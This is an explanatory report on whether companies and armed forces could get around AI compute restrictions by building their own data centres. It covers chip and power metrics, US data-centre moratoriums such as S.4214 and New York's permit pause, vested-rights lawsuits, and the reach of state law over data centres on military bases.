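# Self-built corporate and military data centres as a route around compute restrictions

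## What are self-built data centres, and what restrictions might they get around?

A self-built data centre is a facility that an organisation builds, or has built for it, mainly for its own computing, on land that it owns or leases. Banks, hospitals and government agencies ran data centres long before the current AI boom. These facilities now matter to AI policy because many proposals to slow advanced AI would restrict the physical infrastructure it depends on. Some would halt data centre construction, while others would restrict AI chip sales or cap the amount of computation used for a single model. Researchers call this approach compute governance, where "compute" means the computing power used to develop or run AI. One objection to it is that large companies and armed forces would build their own data centres and continue developing AI.

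### Inside an AI data centre

US law loosely defines a data centre as any facility, occupying all or part of a building, that mainly contains electronic equipment to process, store and transmit digital information. The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Cloud Computing* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, distinguishes AI data centres from ordinary ones by their workload, chips and power demand. An ordinary data centre hosts websites, email and company records, which general-purpose processors (CPUs) can handle. Training or running a large AI model requires enormous numbers of simple calculations at the same time, so operators install graphics processing units (GPUs) or custom chips such as Google's TPUs, often tens of thousands on one site. An advanced GPU draws up to 1,000 watts, about four times as much as a typical data-centre CPU.

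Operators pack the chips closely into racks, cabinets a little over two metres tall, so they can exchange data quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, an explainer from a research group that tracks the growth of AI, describes an Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs, whose processors draw more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in an ordinary data centre commonly draws about 10 kilowatts. Fans alone cannot remove that much heat from an AI rack, so liquid flows through metal plates on the chips, and chillers or cooling towers outside the building release the heat into the air. A substation connects the site to the grid. Some sites also generate their own power from gas, and diesel generators provide backup if the main supply fails. The plans for one data centre that serves the AI developer Anthropic include 238 diesel generators.

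### Megawatts, H100-equivalents and FLOP

The power supply limits how many chips can run, so the industry states the size of a data centre in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW, 1,000 MW). A steady load of 100 MW is about what 80,000 American households use. Chips differ considerably in speed, so megawatts alone do not show how much computing a site can do. Analysts therefore convert chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 GPUs that would match their peak speed. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, for instance, counts a million of Google's TPUv7 chips as 2.3 million H100-equivalents, because each is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100.

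As a rule of thumb, 1 MW supports about 1,000 H100-equivalents, and 1 GW about a million. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI agreements, uses the same ratio when it puts 10 MW at roughly 10,000. 1 MW would run only about 700 actual H100s, because each chip draws up to 700 watts, and roughly twice that including its share of servers, networking and cooling. Newer chips do more work per watt, which raises the average. OpenAI ended 2025 with 1.9 GW of capacity, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or some 900 per MW.

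FLOP stands for floating-point operation, one arithmetic step on decimal numbers. It turns up in two measures that are easy to confuse. The speed of a chip is a number of FLOP per second, while the size of a training run is a total number of FLOP, however long the run took. At its peak an H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, on the 8-bit figures in Epoch AI's *Methodology*. A 100 MW site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could then reach 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Real training runs achieve only a fraction of the peak. If the site managed 30% of it for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, it would perform

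2 × 10²⁰ × 0.3 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

That is also roughly what Epoch AI estimates for the training of Grok 4, a model that the company xAI released in 2025.

### Training, experiments and serving users

Training is the long computation that produces a model. Before that, a developer uses a great deal of computing power on experiments, including smaller trial runs, generating artificial training data, and building complete models that are never released. Once a model is finished, answering each user request takes further computing power, a process called inference.

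AI developers spend most of their research and development computing budgets on work other than final training runs. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared three companies' spending on this computing with the probable cost of the final runs for their released models. Final runs accounted for 9.6% of the spending at OpenAI in 2024, and for 12.3% and 22.6% at Z.ai and MiniMax, two much smaller Chinese developers. The shares of actual computation may differ, because experiments tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do. Even so, an organisation with only enough chips for one large training run could not work the way OpenAI does. It might need fewer experiments if it copied other developers' findings, but Denain and Wu found the evidence for this in their figures inconclusive.

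Frontier AI development means making models that match or surpass the best existing ones. It includes experiments and large-scale testing as well as the training run.

### Who owns the building

The Congressional Research Service's *Data Centers and Their Energy Consumption* (2026) sorts data centres mainly by who owns and uses them. Companies build and run enterprise data centres for their own computing. In a colocation centre, a third-party owner rents out space, equipment or services to several customers. Cloud providers such as Amazon let customers use their machines remotely, and government agencies have data centres of their own.

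"Hyperscale" describes a data centre's size. Industry analysts usually reserve the word for facilities with at least 5,000 servers, 10,000 square feet of floor space and more than 100 MW of power, although some set the power threshold at about 40 MW. Anyone can own one, including a cloud provider, a company that wants the machines for its own use, or a government.

A data centre can be commercially owned and hyperscale in size but located on a military base. Under an enhanced use lease, a private developer can rent land that a branch of the US armed forces is keeping but hardly using, for up to 50 years. The U.S. Army (2026) requested proposals for four bases, where the developer would finance, build, own and operate the data centre. A guide by the law firm Perkins Coie, *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026), explains that the government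 may keep ownership of the land and the right to inspect it. The Washington Times (2026) reported that the Army would receive a dedicated portion of the computing power for each lease as part of its rent.

### The restrictions

Rules can apply at several stages, from building a data centre to completing an AI model. Limits on construction have spread fastest in the United States, where at least 100 localities had approved moratoriums (temporary pauses on data centre development) by July 2026, according to Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* (2026). New York then became the first state to impose one, and a bill in Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, would pause construction of large AI data centres nationwide.

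Limits on chips apply further up the supply chain, through export controls or caps on production. They leave a gap if buyers can rent access to chips they aren't allowed to buy. The Congressional Research Service notes that developers in countries under US export controls have reportedly used cloud providers in third countries to access advanced GPUs remotely. This gap has led to proposals to regulate cloud services too.

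Training thresholds apply to the amount of computation used to train a model. Above a set number of FLOP, a developer has to report the model, get approval for it or refrain from training it. The European Union's AI Act sets a threshold of this kind, as did a now-defunct executive order from President Biden. Epoch AI has criticised such thresholds because newer techniques, such as training on data generated by other models, can use a lot of computing power that the official count often misses.

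| What the rule limits | How it works | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Authorities pause permits or construction, often above a size in MW | New York's pause of up to one year on state environmental permits for data centres of 50 MW or more |
| Chips | Governments restrict exports or cap production | US export controls on advanced AI chips |
| Cloud services | Providers check their customers' identity or turn some away | Proposals to deny cloud access to countries outside an agreement |
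| Training runs | Developers report, seek approval for or forgo runs above a number of FLOP | The threshold in the EU's AI Act |
| Several of these together | States accept common limits and allow inspections | The draft international agreements that Koopmanschap and Barten compare |

The international drafts differ in how many measures they combine. Of the eight sets of proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, seven provide for on-site inspectors and four require an authority to approve training in advance, but only two would cap chip production.

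### The objection

Stefan Bauschard's debating guide *Resolved* (2026) prepares students to argue for or against a federal moratorium on building hyperscale data centres. A short note among its definitions offers the opposing side the argument that a ban on hyperscale sites would leave AI to corporations and the military, because they "could build their own enterprise versions". Bauschard presents this as a line for debaters to use and gives no figures for it. The argument is as much that a ban would be unfair as that it would be ineffective. Elsewhere in the guide, he argues that scarce computing power goes to whoever can pay most, and he names defence, the big cloud companies and finance.

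Single-company data centres can be any size, although Bauschard describes "enterprise" data centres as both single-company and small, and contrasts them with hyperscale ones. The leading AI developers already train their models in enormous sites that they own or that cloud companies have built with them in mind. SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, develops models and owns Colossus 2 in Memphis, the largest AI data centre in Epoch AI's database in late 2026. Colossus 2 has 1,246 MW for its computing equipment alone and almost 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Meta owns the 676 MW Prometheus site in Ohio. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) confirms that OpenAI and Anthropic still rent most of their computing power. However, some of what they rent looks very much like a site of their own. Oracle owns an 824 MW campus in Abilene, Texas, that serves OpenAI, and Amazon owns a 1,037 MW campus in New Carlisle,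 Indiana, that serves Anthropic.

A company can also build a data centre for its own use and later rent it to others. xAI built its first Memphis data centre, Colossus 1, for its own models, and in 2026 agreed to rent all of it to Anthropic.

All of these sites are hyperscale by any definition in use, and a company facility big enough for frontier work usually will be too. If "enterprise versions" means large sites that their owners use themselves, a hyperscale ban is aimed at them, and they escape only if the rule exempts them. If it means small sites, they may well escape, but a 20 MW facility holds around 20,000 H100-equivalents, about one seventieth of Colossus 2, so an owner would need dozens of them working together. This is plausible, since Epoch AI cautions that the many data centres below 100 MW could add up to significant computing power, but it is harder than the phrase "enterprise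 versions" makes it sound.

The military half of the objection has the same ambiguity. The U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026) announced the choice of private partners for data centres at Fort Bliss in Texas and Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, and its title describes their size as "hyperscaled".

The objection succeeds only if three things are true. The rules must fail to cover these sites, either because the text exempts them or because the regulator has no authority there. The sites must be able to supply enough computing power, which takes chips and electricity as well as a building. And their owners must be able to use that computing power for frontier development, including the experiments and testing it requires, while any limits on chips and training stay in force. A site can easily meet one of these conditions and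 fail another. An army base might be outside the reach of a state's pause on permits but have hardly any AI chips, and a company might own a million chips but still need a licence for the training run it plans.

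## Do construction limits cover a data centre that a company builds for itself?

Most construction limits cover a data centre that a company builds for itself, if it is large enough. American limits define a data centre by its power demand, its equipment or what it does, and hardly any depend on whether the owner or a paying customer will use the machines. Like any other developer, a company that builds for itself can avoid a limit by staying below the size threshold, building where there is no limit, or getting its permits before the limit takes effect. A bill in Congress would remove most of these options, but it has not passed.

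### The federal bill

Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (S.4214) in the U.S. Senate on March 25, 2026. Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced an identical bill in the House in June, according to *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation*, a survey of data centre moratoriums by the law firm WilmerHale.

A site meets the bill's definition of an "artificial intelligence data center" if someone develops or operates AI models there "at scale", however small the site is. It also meets the definition if its rated capacity or peak load exceeds 20 MW and it can either deliver at least 20 kW to a single server rack or cool its hardware with liquid. These features are typical of AI data centres. A site that meets this second test counts even if its owner promises to run something other than AI there.

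The bill doesn't define "at scale" or direct any agency to define it. Training a frontier model would surely qualify. Running a chatbot for a company's own staff might not, and the courts would probably have to decide.

S.4214 treats everything on a single site, or on "contiguous, adjacent, or otherwise connected sites", as one data centre if the same entity owns or operates it. An owner therefore could not avoid the 20 MW threshold by splitting a large facility into smaller ones on these sites. Companies under common control count as one entity, so setting up a subsidiary for each building would not help. The rule applies to both single-occupant and multi-occupant sites, so private use is not grounds for an exemption. Neighbouring plots qualify, but it is unclear whether "otherwise connected" covers sites in different towns linked by fibre. If it does, a developer that trains one model across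 several distant sites has a single data centre under the bill. If it doesn't, each site is assessed separately, although any that works on AI at scale would still be covered.

From the day S.4214 became law, the "construction or upgrading" of new or existing AI data centres could not "commence or proceed". "Proceed" means that builders would have to stop work on half-finished sites. The bill doesn't define "upgrading", but because it counts server racks and other equipment as part of a data centre, replacing old chips with faster ones in a finished hall could well be an upgrade. On that reading, a company couldn't add computing power inside its existing buildings. The bill would not shut down Colossus 2 or any other completed site, though, so its owner could go on training models with the chips already installed.

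The moratorium has no end date. It would end only after Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, spread the economic gains to workers, and prevent new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the climate and local communities. One of those laws would also have to explicitly end the moratorium. In *Resolved*, Bauschard places this somewhere between a pause of several years and a conditional ban.

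To check compliance, the Secretary of Energy could issue subpoenas, demand written answers, inspect sites and make future permits conditional on obeying the law. The Secretary would also publish quarterly reports on the finances, energy and water use of every AI data centre, which would make a large private site hard to hide. The bill sets no penalty for building anyway, so enforcement would probably rely on court orders and withheld permits. The bill has no exemption for military sites, but it might still not bind the armed forces.

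### Ordinary company computing

Bauschard reads the definition as covering practically every modern AI training site but not "ordinary enterprise IT". This is right for a company whose computers only store records and handle email. The bill would not cover a bank with air-cooled racks of 10 kilowatts each, even if its data centre drew 30 MW. But the text refers to "a single server rack", so one high-power rack, or liquid cooling for a handful of machines, might be enough to bring that site under the bill.

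A company loses the exemption once it does enough AI work on the site. A bank that trains its own fraud-detection models, or a hospital group that runs a language model over all its records, could fall under the bill with a 2 MW server hall.

That counts against the argument in Bauschard's own guide that corporations would get around a ban with enterprise data centres. Under S.4214 they could still build data centres for payroll and email, but not for frontier AI. The argument is stronger against a moratorium on hyperscale construction alone, which would not cover a 15 MW training site. What companies could still build for themselves under a limit depends heavily on whether it has a use test like S.4214's. The state and county measures that have come closest to the bill in ambition rely on size instead.

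### New York's two versions

Both houses of New York's legislature passed the New York State Assembly's *Responsible data center development act* (2026) in June. For one year, it would bar the state's Department of Environmental Conservation from issuing any permit to a data centre with a peak demand of 20 MW or more. Like S.4214, it adds together facilities under common ownership or control, but only at the same site, so a company could build two 15 MW centres a few miles apart without reaching the threshold. It exempts changes to existing permits, projects that start construction by the day the law takes effect, and research facilities controlled by a public research institution. Governor Kathy Hochul had neither signed nor vetoed the bill by November 23, 2026, and has until the end of the year to decide, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy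 warnings* (2026).

Hochul instead signed Executive Order 62 on July 14. It tells the same department to stop processing discretionary permits for building or expanding data centres that can consume 50 MW or more. A permit is discretionary if officials have to judge whether to grant it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) gives wetlands, air, water and stormwater permits as examples. According to Hodgson Russ' *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, developers can still obtain routine registrations and coverage under standing general permits. Towns and counties can still issue their own permits. A data centre of any size can therefore go ahead if it needs no discretionary state permits.

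The order is stricter than the bill in one respect. According to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in New York* (2026), breaking ground does not exempt a project; exemption depends on whether the department had declared its permit application complete before July 14. A company also cannot avoid the order by describing its server building as something else. Kosek and Lee (2026), in *New York Imposes One-Year Moratorium On Data Center Construction*, note that the department can require any applicant to state in writing whether a project involves a data centre.

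The order excludes facilities "primarily used for manufacturing, research, education, or medical care", which could favour a company that builds for itself. Hodgson Russ describes research as broadly defined, so an AI developer might claim that a site it used only for experiments and training is a research facility, whereas a company that rents machines to customers could hardly do so. However, DLA Piper's examples, academic facilities and the state's Empire AI consortium, suggest that the governor had universities in mind, and it is far from certain that officials would accept the claim from a company.

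Lawyers also disagree about how long the pause will last. It ends when another state agency finishes studying the environmental impact of data centres. Davis Wright Tremaine says the order sets no deadline for that study. Kosek and Lee say it sets a 12-month deadline, but that the pause lasts until the agency reports rather than ending on a fixed date.

### Maine, Montgomery County and other places

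Maine nearly acted before New York. Its legislature passed LD 307, which would have stopped state and municipal permits for data centres of 20 MW or more until November 1, 2027, according to the governor's veto message (Maine Governor's Office, 2026). Maine House Democrats said the ban also covered approvals to operate a data centre and approvals from quasi-independent state bodies. By including municipal permits, the bill would have closed the local route that New York's order leaves open. Governor Janet Mills agreed that a moratorium was appropriate but vetoed this one in April 2026 because it had no exemption for a project in Jay (Budion, 2026, *Gov. Mills vetoes landmark data center ban*).

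Montgomery County in Maryland adopted an 18-month pause in July. Its definition, quoted by The Banner (2026), covers "a building or group of buildings" with an aggregate demand of at least 25 MW. The definition applies regardless of who owns the buildings, so dividing a campus between companies would not avoid the pause. S&P Global (2026) reported that the council also adopted a zoning amendment that temporarily prohibits new hyperscale facilities. In a July update, the Montgomery County Council (2026) had set out a plan to prohibit them in every zone of the county.

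Limits of 20 to 25 MW have become common because, according to National Law Review's *Data Centers on the Ballot*, they roughly separate what the public thinks of as a normal data centre from a hyperscale campus. The article also reports critics' complaints that the numbers lack a technical basis and rest on outdated figures for the average facility. The Rockefeller Institute lists proposals with thresholds from 1 MW to 100 MW, including 5 MW in South Carolina and 100 MW in Vermont. Under the Vermont threshold, a company could build a 90 MW site with about 90,000 H100-equivalents without being subject to the rule.

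Local rules vary just as much in how they treat existing sites. Edmond, Oklahoma, accepts no rezoning or building-permit applications to build, expand or operate a data centre, according to Greenwood's *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (2026). San Antonio has chosen special permits and strict requirements instead of a pause. Texas Public Radio reported in *Data center growth is migrating to rural areas in the state* (2026) that these apply to planned data centres and expansions, but not to the 23 existing data centres.

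Many companies also keep servers in a building that has another purpose. Zoning codes commonly distinguish the main use of a property from an accessory use, which is smaller and supports the main one, as a car park supports a hospital. A server room that serves the offices upstairs would normally be accessory, so a rule that regulates data centres only as a main use would not cover it. Cleveland seems to have taken this approach. *Briefing 09/24/2026* (Data Center Watch, 2026) links to the city council's announcement of a temporary pause on new "standalone" data centres. New York's order has a similar effect for factories and hospitals, because it excludes facilities whose primary use is something else. Elsewhere, the size threshold exempts most server rooms, since few come anywhere near 20 MW. None of this would help a frontier developer much, because a training site that draws 100 MW is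 hard to present as an accessory to an office.

### Four projects under five rules

The table applies the rules to four projects, assuming that each is in the territory the rule covers, belongs to a private company and does not yet have its permits.

| Rule | Bank's 5 MW server hall | 18 MW liquid-cooled site for AI training | 60 MW extension of a 200 MW AI campus | New 300 MW AI site with its own power plant |
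|---|---|---|---|---|
| S.4214 (not law) | Only if the bank develops or runs AI there at scale | Yes, if the training is "at scale" | Yes | Yes |
| New York bill, 20 MW (unsigned) | No | No | Probably not, because it exempts sites already under way and changes to existing permits | Yes, if a utility or municipality supplies electricity, gas or water |
| New York order, 50 MW (in force) | No | No | Yes, if it needs a discretionary state permit | Yes, if it needs a discretionary state permit |
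| Maine's LD 307, 20 MW (vetoed) | No | No | Probably, if it needs a new permit | Yes |
| Montgomery County, 25 MW (in force) | No | No, unless nearby buildings bring the total to 25 MW | Probably, because demand counts across a group of buildings | Yes |

The largest gap is for the 18 MW training site, which only S.4214 would cover. A company could build several such sites in different towns without falling under any of the other rules, but it would need around 80 of them to match Colossus 2.

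Generating its own electricity does little to exempt the 300 MW site from the limits. New York's bill comes closest to exempting it, because the bill defines a data centre partly by its dealings with utilities. A facility counts if it receives electricity, gas or water from a utility or municipality, has asked for any of these, or has caused the supplier some expense over providing them. To avoid the bill, the owner would have to do without utility or municipal supplies of all three. A gas-fired plant that buys its fuel from the local gas company would still bring the site under the bill. Under the executive order, a private power plant could make the owner's position worse. A 300 MW gas plant would almost certainly need a state air permit, which the department has stopped processing, whereas a site that took its power from the grid might need fewer state approvals.

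### Vested rights and developers' lawsuits

A developer that has gone far enough with a project under the old rules has a vested right to finish it under them. In some states a valid permit is enough, while others also require substantial spending or building work in reliance on it. This protection depends on timing, not on who will use the computers, so it helps a self-builder and a commercial landlord equally.

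The developer ECO TIP West has sued to invalidate a moratorium in Chatham County, North Carolina, arguing that state law gave it a vested right to continue with its planned 750 MW data centre, according to WilmerHale. It had a county zoning permit confirming that it could build a data centre on its land by right, and it says it spent more than $11 million on the project before the county adopted the moratorium. If its argument succeeds, a county moratorium would do little to stop any company that had obtained its zoning permit early.

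Hill County was the first Texas county to adopt a moratorium. The developer RCM Hill sued in federal court for $100 million, arguing that Texas counties generally have no zoning power. The commissioners withdrew the moratorium after two weeks and replaced it with a checklist for developers. RCM Hill then dropped the case in return for $100,000 in legal fees, so no court ruled on whether the county had the power to impose a moratorium. The county's weak position is typical of rural Texas. Adrian Shelley of the campaign group Public Citizen told Texas Public Radio that a developer who can find land, water and energy can usually build in a county, and that the county has no absolute control over any of the three.

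The developer of what would be California's largest data centre is contesting Imperial County's moratorium. The county adopted the moratorium as an emergency measure, and the developer argues that such a measure requires an immediate threat to public health, safety or welfare, not just local opposition. At a hearing in July 2026, the court pressed the county to say what irreparable harm justified the moratorium.

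These disputes leave the law unsettled. As of November 20, 2026, Legal 500's *Data Centers And Local Moratoria* (2026) found little case law on data centre moratoriums. It says a permanent local ban is almost certain to fail in court because it illegally excludes a lawful use of land, and reports that local governments have therefore turned to temporary pauses. Marshall County, Indiana, has nonetheless made its ban permanent, according to Indiana Public Media's *Over half of Indiana counties now restrict data centers* (2026).

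State vested-rights law would not protect anyone from S.4214, because a federal statute overrides it. The owner of a half-built site could still seek compensation under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay for property it takes. Bauschard points to *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), in which the Supreme Court held that a temporary building moratorium is not automatically a taking. Courts must weigh the facts of each case, and the justices said they should be especially sceptical of moratoriums that last more than a year. S.4214 would invite such claims because it would halt projects on which companies have already spent billions, with no date for restarting. If the government lost, it would have to pay compensation, but the sites could stay shut.

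### Could Congress reach a self-powered site?

Congress has no general power over building, so its best authority for a bill like S.4214 is its power to regulate commerce between the states. Bauschard suggests that the safest moratorium would set conditions on grid connections and federal financing, but he doubts that even this could reach a self-powered site that operates only within one state. His doubt is reasonable for a rule tied to the grid, since the site's owner would never apply for a connection. But S.4214 would ban the construction itself, so a court would have to decide whether a private data centre affects interstate commerce.

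Supreme Court precedent mostly favours Congress here. In *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), the Court upheld a federal penalty on a farmer who had exceeded his wheat quota, even though he meant to use the extra wheat on his own farm, because many farmers doing the same would affect the national market. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), it applied similar reasoning to cannabis that Californians grew at home for medical use. A company that trains AI on its own machines is much like the wheat farmer, since it supplies itself with computing power it might otherwise buy. Its chips also come from outside the state, and it will usually sell the resulting models nationwide.

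Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce has limits. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), the Court struck down a federal ban on guns near schools, partly because carrying a gun is not an economic activity and partly because the law did not require any link to interstate commerce. Building a data centre is plainly an economic activity. S.4214 also lacks a stated link, since neither its findings nor its definitions mention interstate commerce, but Congress could add one with a short amendment. The owner of a self-powered site might be able to argue in court that the law exceeds Congress's power, but would probably lose.

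### How many limits there are, and what they miss

Brookings's July 2026 total of at least 100 local moratoriums is well out of date. In August, Georgetown Climate Center's *What to Make of Data Center Moratoriums?* cited a count of more than 530 local laws that ban or restrict data centres, including zoning restrictions as well as pauses. By October, nearly 500 towns, cities and counties had passed a moratorium or a ban, according to ABC 10 News San Diego's *Nearly 500 communities across the country have paused data centers* (2026). The categories overlap and change quickly. In Indiana, where at least 50 counties had acted, 32 had moratoriums, 14 had regulatory ordinances and four did not permit data centres.

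Voters have since backed tighter limits in 40 of the 41 local measures on the November 3 ballot, often a 25 MW cap, the National Law Review reported. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has 245 data centres operating or under construction, has paused applications for new ones and for electrical substations for 12 months, according to a Russian trade report, ServerNews' *Округ Лаудон в «Аллее дата-центров» ввёл годовой мораторий на подачу заявок*. Denton, Texas, approved one of the newest pauses, which lasts 90 days, as CBS News reported in December in *Denton City Council unanimously approves 90-day data center moratorium*.

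Few of these measures have affected much computing power so far. The research firm SemiAnalysis compared the active restrictions with records of thousands of projects, and Tom's Hardware's *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects* reported the results in October. Areas with a moratorium contained about 21 GW of planned data centres, but only three projects, totalling about 2.3 GW, were likely to face a delay. The firm expected 38 GW to come online nationwide in 2027.

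Two of the sites that avoided local moratoriums belong to companies that build for themselves, and neither company needed an exemption for private use. Google has a campus in Michigan on industrial land that was already zoned for data processing, so the local moratorium does not affect it. SpaceX plans a data centre in Brownsville, Texas, on land that the city removed from its boundaries, so the city's moratorium does not apply there.

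State governments can close some of these gaps, because moving a city boundary does not take a site out of the state. Governor Greg Abbott of Texas has told the state's environmental agency not to issue permits for data centre projects until the grid operator completes a review, which one law firm expects to take until mid-December. The SemiAnalysis estimate does not include this pause, so the capacity delayed may exceed 2.3 GW. But the pause comes too late to affect much of the capacity due in 2027, because builders were already putting up the structures for 22 of the 38 GW.

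## Do construction limits bind data centres on military land?

State and local construction limits have little force over a data centre that the armed forces build for themselves on their own land. A private company that leases land on a base can probably ignore local zoning, but it still needs air and water permits, owes some local taxes and depends on state-regulated utilities unless it generates its own power. Congress can restrict both kinds of site, but it must do so explicitly to stop the Pentagon from building.

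### Why state law is weak on a base

The US Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law. Since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819), the Supreme Court has held that states therefore cannot tax or regulate the federal government unless Congress clearly consents. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), Kentucky tried to make Fort Knox and Fort Campbell obtain state air permits. The Clean Air Act required federal facilities to comply with state pollution requirements, but it did not clearly mention permits, so the Court ruled that the bases could operate without them. Congress amended the Act the following year to require federal facilities to obtain state permits.

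Whether state law applies also depends on the legal status of the land. States keep jurisdiction over most federal land, so state law applies to private people and companies there unless it conflicts with federal law. Some bases, or parts of them, are federal enclaves, where the state has given up its jurisdiction and Congress alone makes the law. State laws already in force when the state gave up jurisdiction generally continue to apply, but later ones apply only if Congress permits it.

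Two Supreme Court cases decided on the same day in 1943 depended on this difference. Pennsylvania and California each set minimum prices for milk, and each tried to punish a dairy that had sold milk to the armed forces for less. Pennsylvania won *Penn Dairies v. Milk Control Commission* because it still had jurisdiction over the land where the military camp stood, but California lost *Pacific Coast Dairy v. Department of Agriculture* because the sales took place in an enclave, Moffett Field. By the same reasoning, a state moratorium passed in 2026 would not apply in an enclave from the 1940s, even to a private company.

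Developers have to check whether construction limits apply at each site. In November 2026, the Army asked for proposals to build power plants, with optional data centres, at nine bases. According to the National Law Review (2026), the Army said in its request that only some of the sites are under exclusive federal jurisdiction.

### How far the protection extends to a private tenant

A company that leases federal land or sells to the government does not become part of the government. Under *North Dakota v. United States* (1990), a state may regulate a business that deals with the federal government as long as the rule does not regulate the government directly or discriminate against it or the businesses it deals with. New York's executive order does not discriminate in this way, because its 50 MW threshold is the same on and off a base. A state law aimed only at data centres on bases would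 probably be struck down. The Supreme Court struck down a similarly targeted law in *United States v. Washington* (2022), because it made injury claims easier only for people who worked for federal contractors at one nuclear site.

A company has a stronger claim to protection when it does the government's work. In *GEO Group v. Newsom* (2022), a federal appeals court found that California probably could not ban private immigration jails, because the ban would have overridden the federal government's decision to use them. A contractor that ran a classified data centre solely for the Army could make the same argument. Most tenants under enhanced use leases could not, because they rent land from the Army without necessarily working for it. In its November request, the Army does not commit to buying electricity or computing from the developers. The Texas Tribune reported that the investment firm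 Carlyle Group plans to use most of the Fort Bliss data centre for its own business, while the military gets access to a more secure portion.

Zoning is the easiest local limit for a tenant to escape. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock Co.* (1987), the Supreme Court let California require an environmental permit from a company mining in a national forest. The majority distinguished environmental regulation, which limits the damage from any use of the land, from land-use planning, which chooses the use. It assumed, without deciding, that California could not impose land-use planning in a national forest. Montgomery County's pause on data centres forbids one particular use, so a court would probably treat it as land-use planning and refuse to apply it to a base. This is not certain, because different statutes govern forests and bases. The National Law Review nevertheless lists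 reduced exposure to local land-use rules among the reasons developers, who were wary of bases in 2025, might now prefer them.

Air and water permits are a bigger obstacle. Since 1977, the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act have required federal facilities to follow state pollution rules, including permit requirements, as private owners must. Even an Army-owned gas plant would therefore need a state air permit. The president can exempt a federal agency's own source of pollution, usually for a year at a time, if this is in the "paramount interest of the United States". Turbines owned by a corporate tenant would not obviously qualify.

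New York's executive order works through these permits, so it is the kind of state limit most likely to delay a base project. A tenant with a large gas plant on a New York base would need an air permit that the state has stopped processing. The tenant could argue that the state is controlling land use, because a factory with identical turbines could still get the permit. This argument is good under *Granite Rock* but untested. The Texas pause on environmental permits could cause similar delays at Fort Bliss, where Army officials say gas turbines are the most likely source of power.

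A tenant also has to pay some local taxes. States cannot tax federal land, but the statute that authorises the leases lets state and local governments tax "the interest of a lessee". The Texas Tribune reported that the buildings at Fort Bliss could therefore owe local property tax, depending partly on whether Carlyle or the Army ends up owning them. Carlyle may owe tax even if the Army owns them. In *Offutt Housing Co. v. Sarpy County* (1956), the Supreme Court let a Nebraska county tax a developer on the full value of housing at an air force base, although the government held title to it. The Court reasoned that the buildings would wear out before the lease ended, which left their whole value with the developer. But in *Phillips Chemical Co. v. Dumas Independent School District* (1960), the Court struck down a Texas tax because it treated tenants on federal land worse than tenants on state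 land.

A data centre on a military base is still exposed to state regulation if it connects to the local electricity grid, because a state commission regulates the utility. A state that delays or sets conditions on connections for large users can therefore affect a tenant on a base. Federal law also requires government agencies to follow state rules on which utility serves which area when they buy electricity, although the military can buy elsewhere if the local utility can't or won't provide the reliability it needs for national defence. Tenants can avoid most of this by generating their own power, and the Army's November request excludes data centres without a power plant. But a gas plant on the base needs an air permit, which is also a state approval.

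Water gives a city less leverage. Fort Bliss has its own wells, which draw on the same aquifer that supplies most of El Paso. El Paso Water, the city's utility, can provide backup, but the base could keep pumping if the utility refused a connection.

### The lease and the federal review

10 U.S.C. 2667 authorises enhanced use leases. These leases normally last no more than five years, and the military can revoke them at will. The head of the military department that holds the land can waive both conditions after finding that this would promote national defence or serve the public interest, so data centre developers can get 50-year terms. The military must normally hold a competition for each lease and charge at least the market rent, which the tenant can pay in services.

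President Trump's Executive Order 14318 of July 2025 directed the Secretary of Defense to identify suitable sites on bases and lease them competitively for data centres and their power supplies. The order relies on section 2667 and creates no leasing power of its own, so Congress could stop such leases by amending that one statute. Congress normally has to authorise and fund the construction of a data centre that the Pentagon owns, which gives it more control than it has over a privately financed lease.

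Federal environmental law still applies to the leases. Signing one is a federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act, so the Army must study the environmental effects first. It may also have to consult other bodies about historic sites and endangered species. Executive Order 14318 directed agencies to speed up such reviews, partly by identifying types of project that need no detailed study, but it cannot repeal the statute. Perkins Coie warns that these reviews could make federal land slower to develop than the industry wants.

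Review under the National Environmental Policy Act can delay a project, but it doesn't give opponents a veto. The agency must consider environmental harm and can then go ahead anyway. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how much a review must cover.

### Local officials near the bases

Officials near the bases have so far described their role as advisory. El Paso Water said the Army had only recently brought it into discussions about Fort Bliss, and that construction and water use would be "entirely on federal property". It offered to share ideas on protecting the region's water. El Paso Electric, the area's private utility, said Fort Bliss's leaders would decide how to power the site and whether to connect it to the grid. David Fitzgerald, the Army's deputy undersecretary, said the Army was looking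 for common ground with the city, but also called the project a "strategic priority".

WHRO's *Military data centers are sparking opposition* (2026) reported that local leaders may be powerless to stop data centres on military land, and that some are weighing neighbours' concerns against their community's traditional support for the military. One possible data centre near Eielson Air Force Base in Alaska would occupy part of a military recreation area that local families use.

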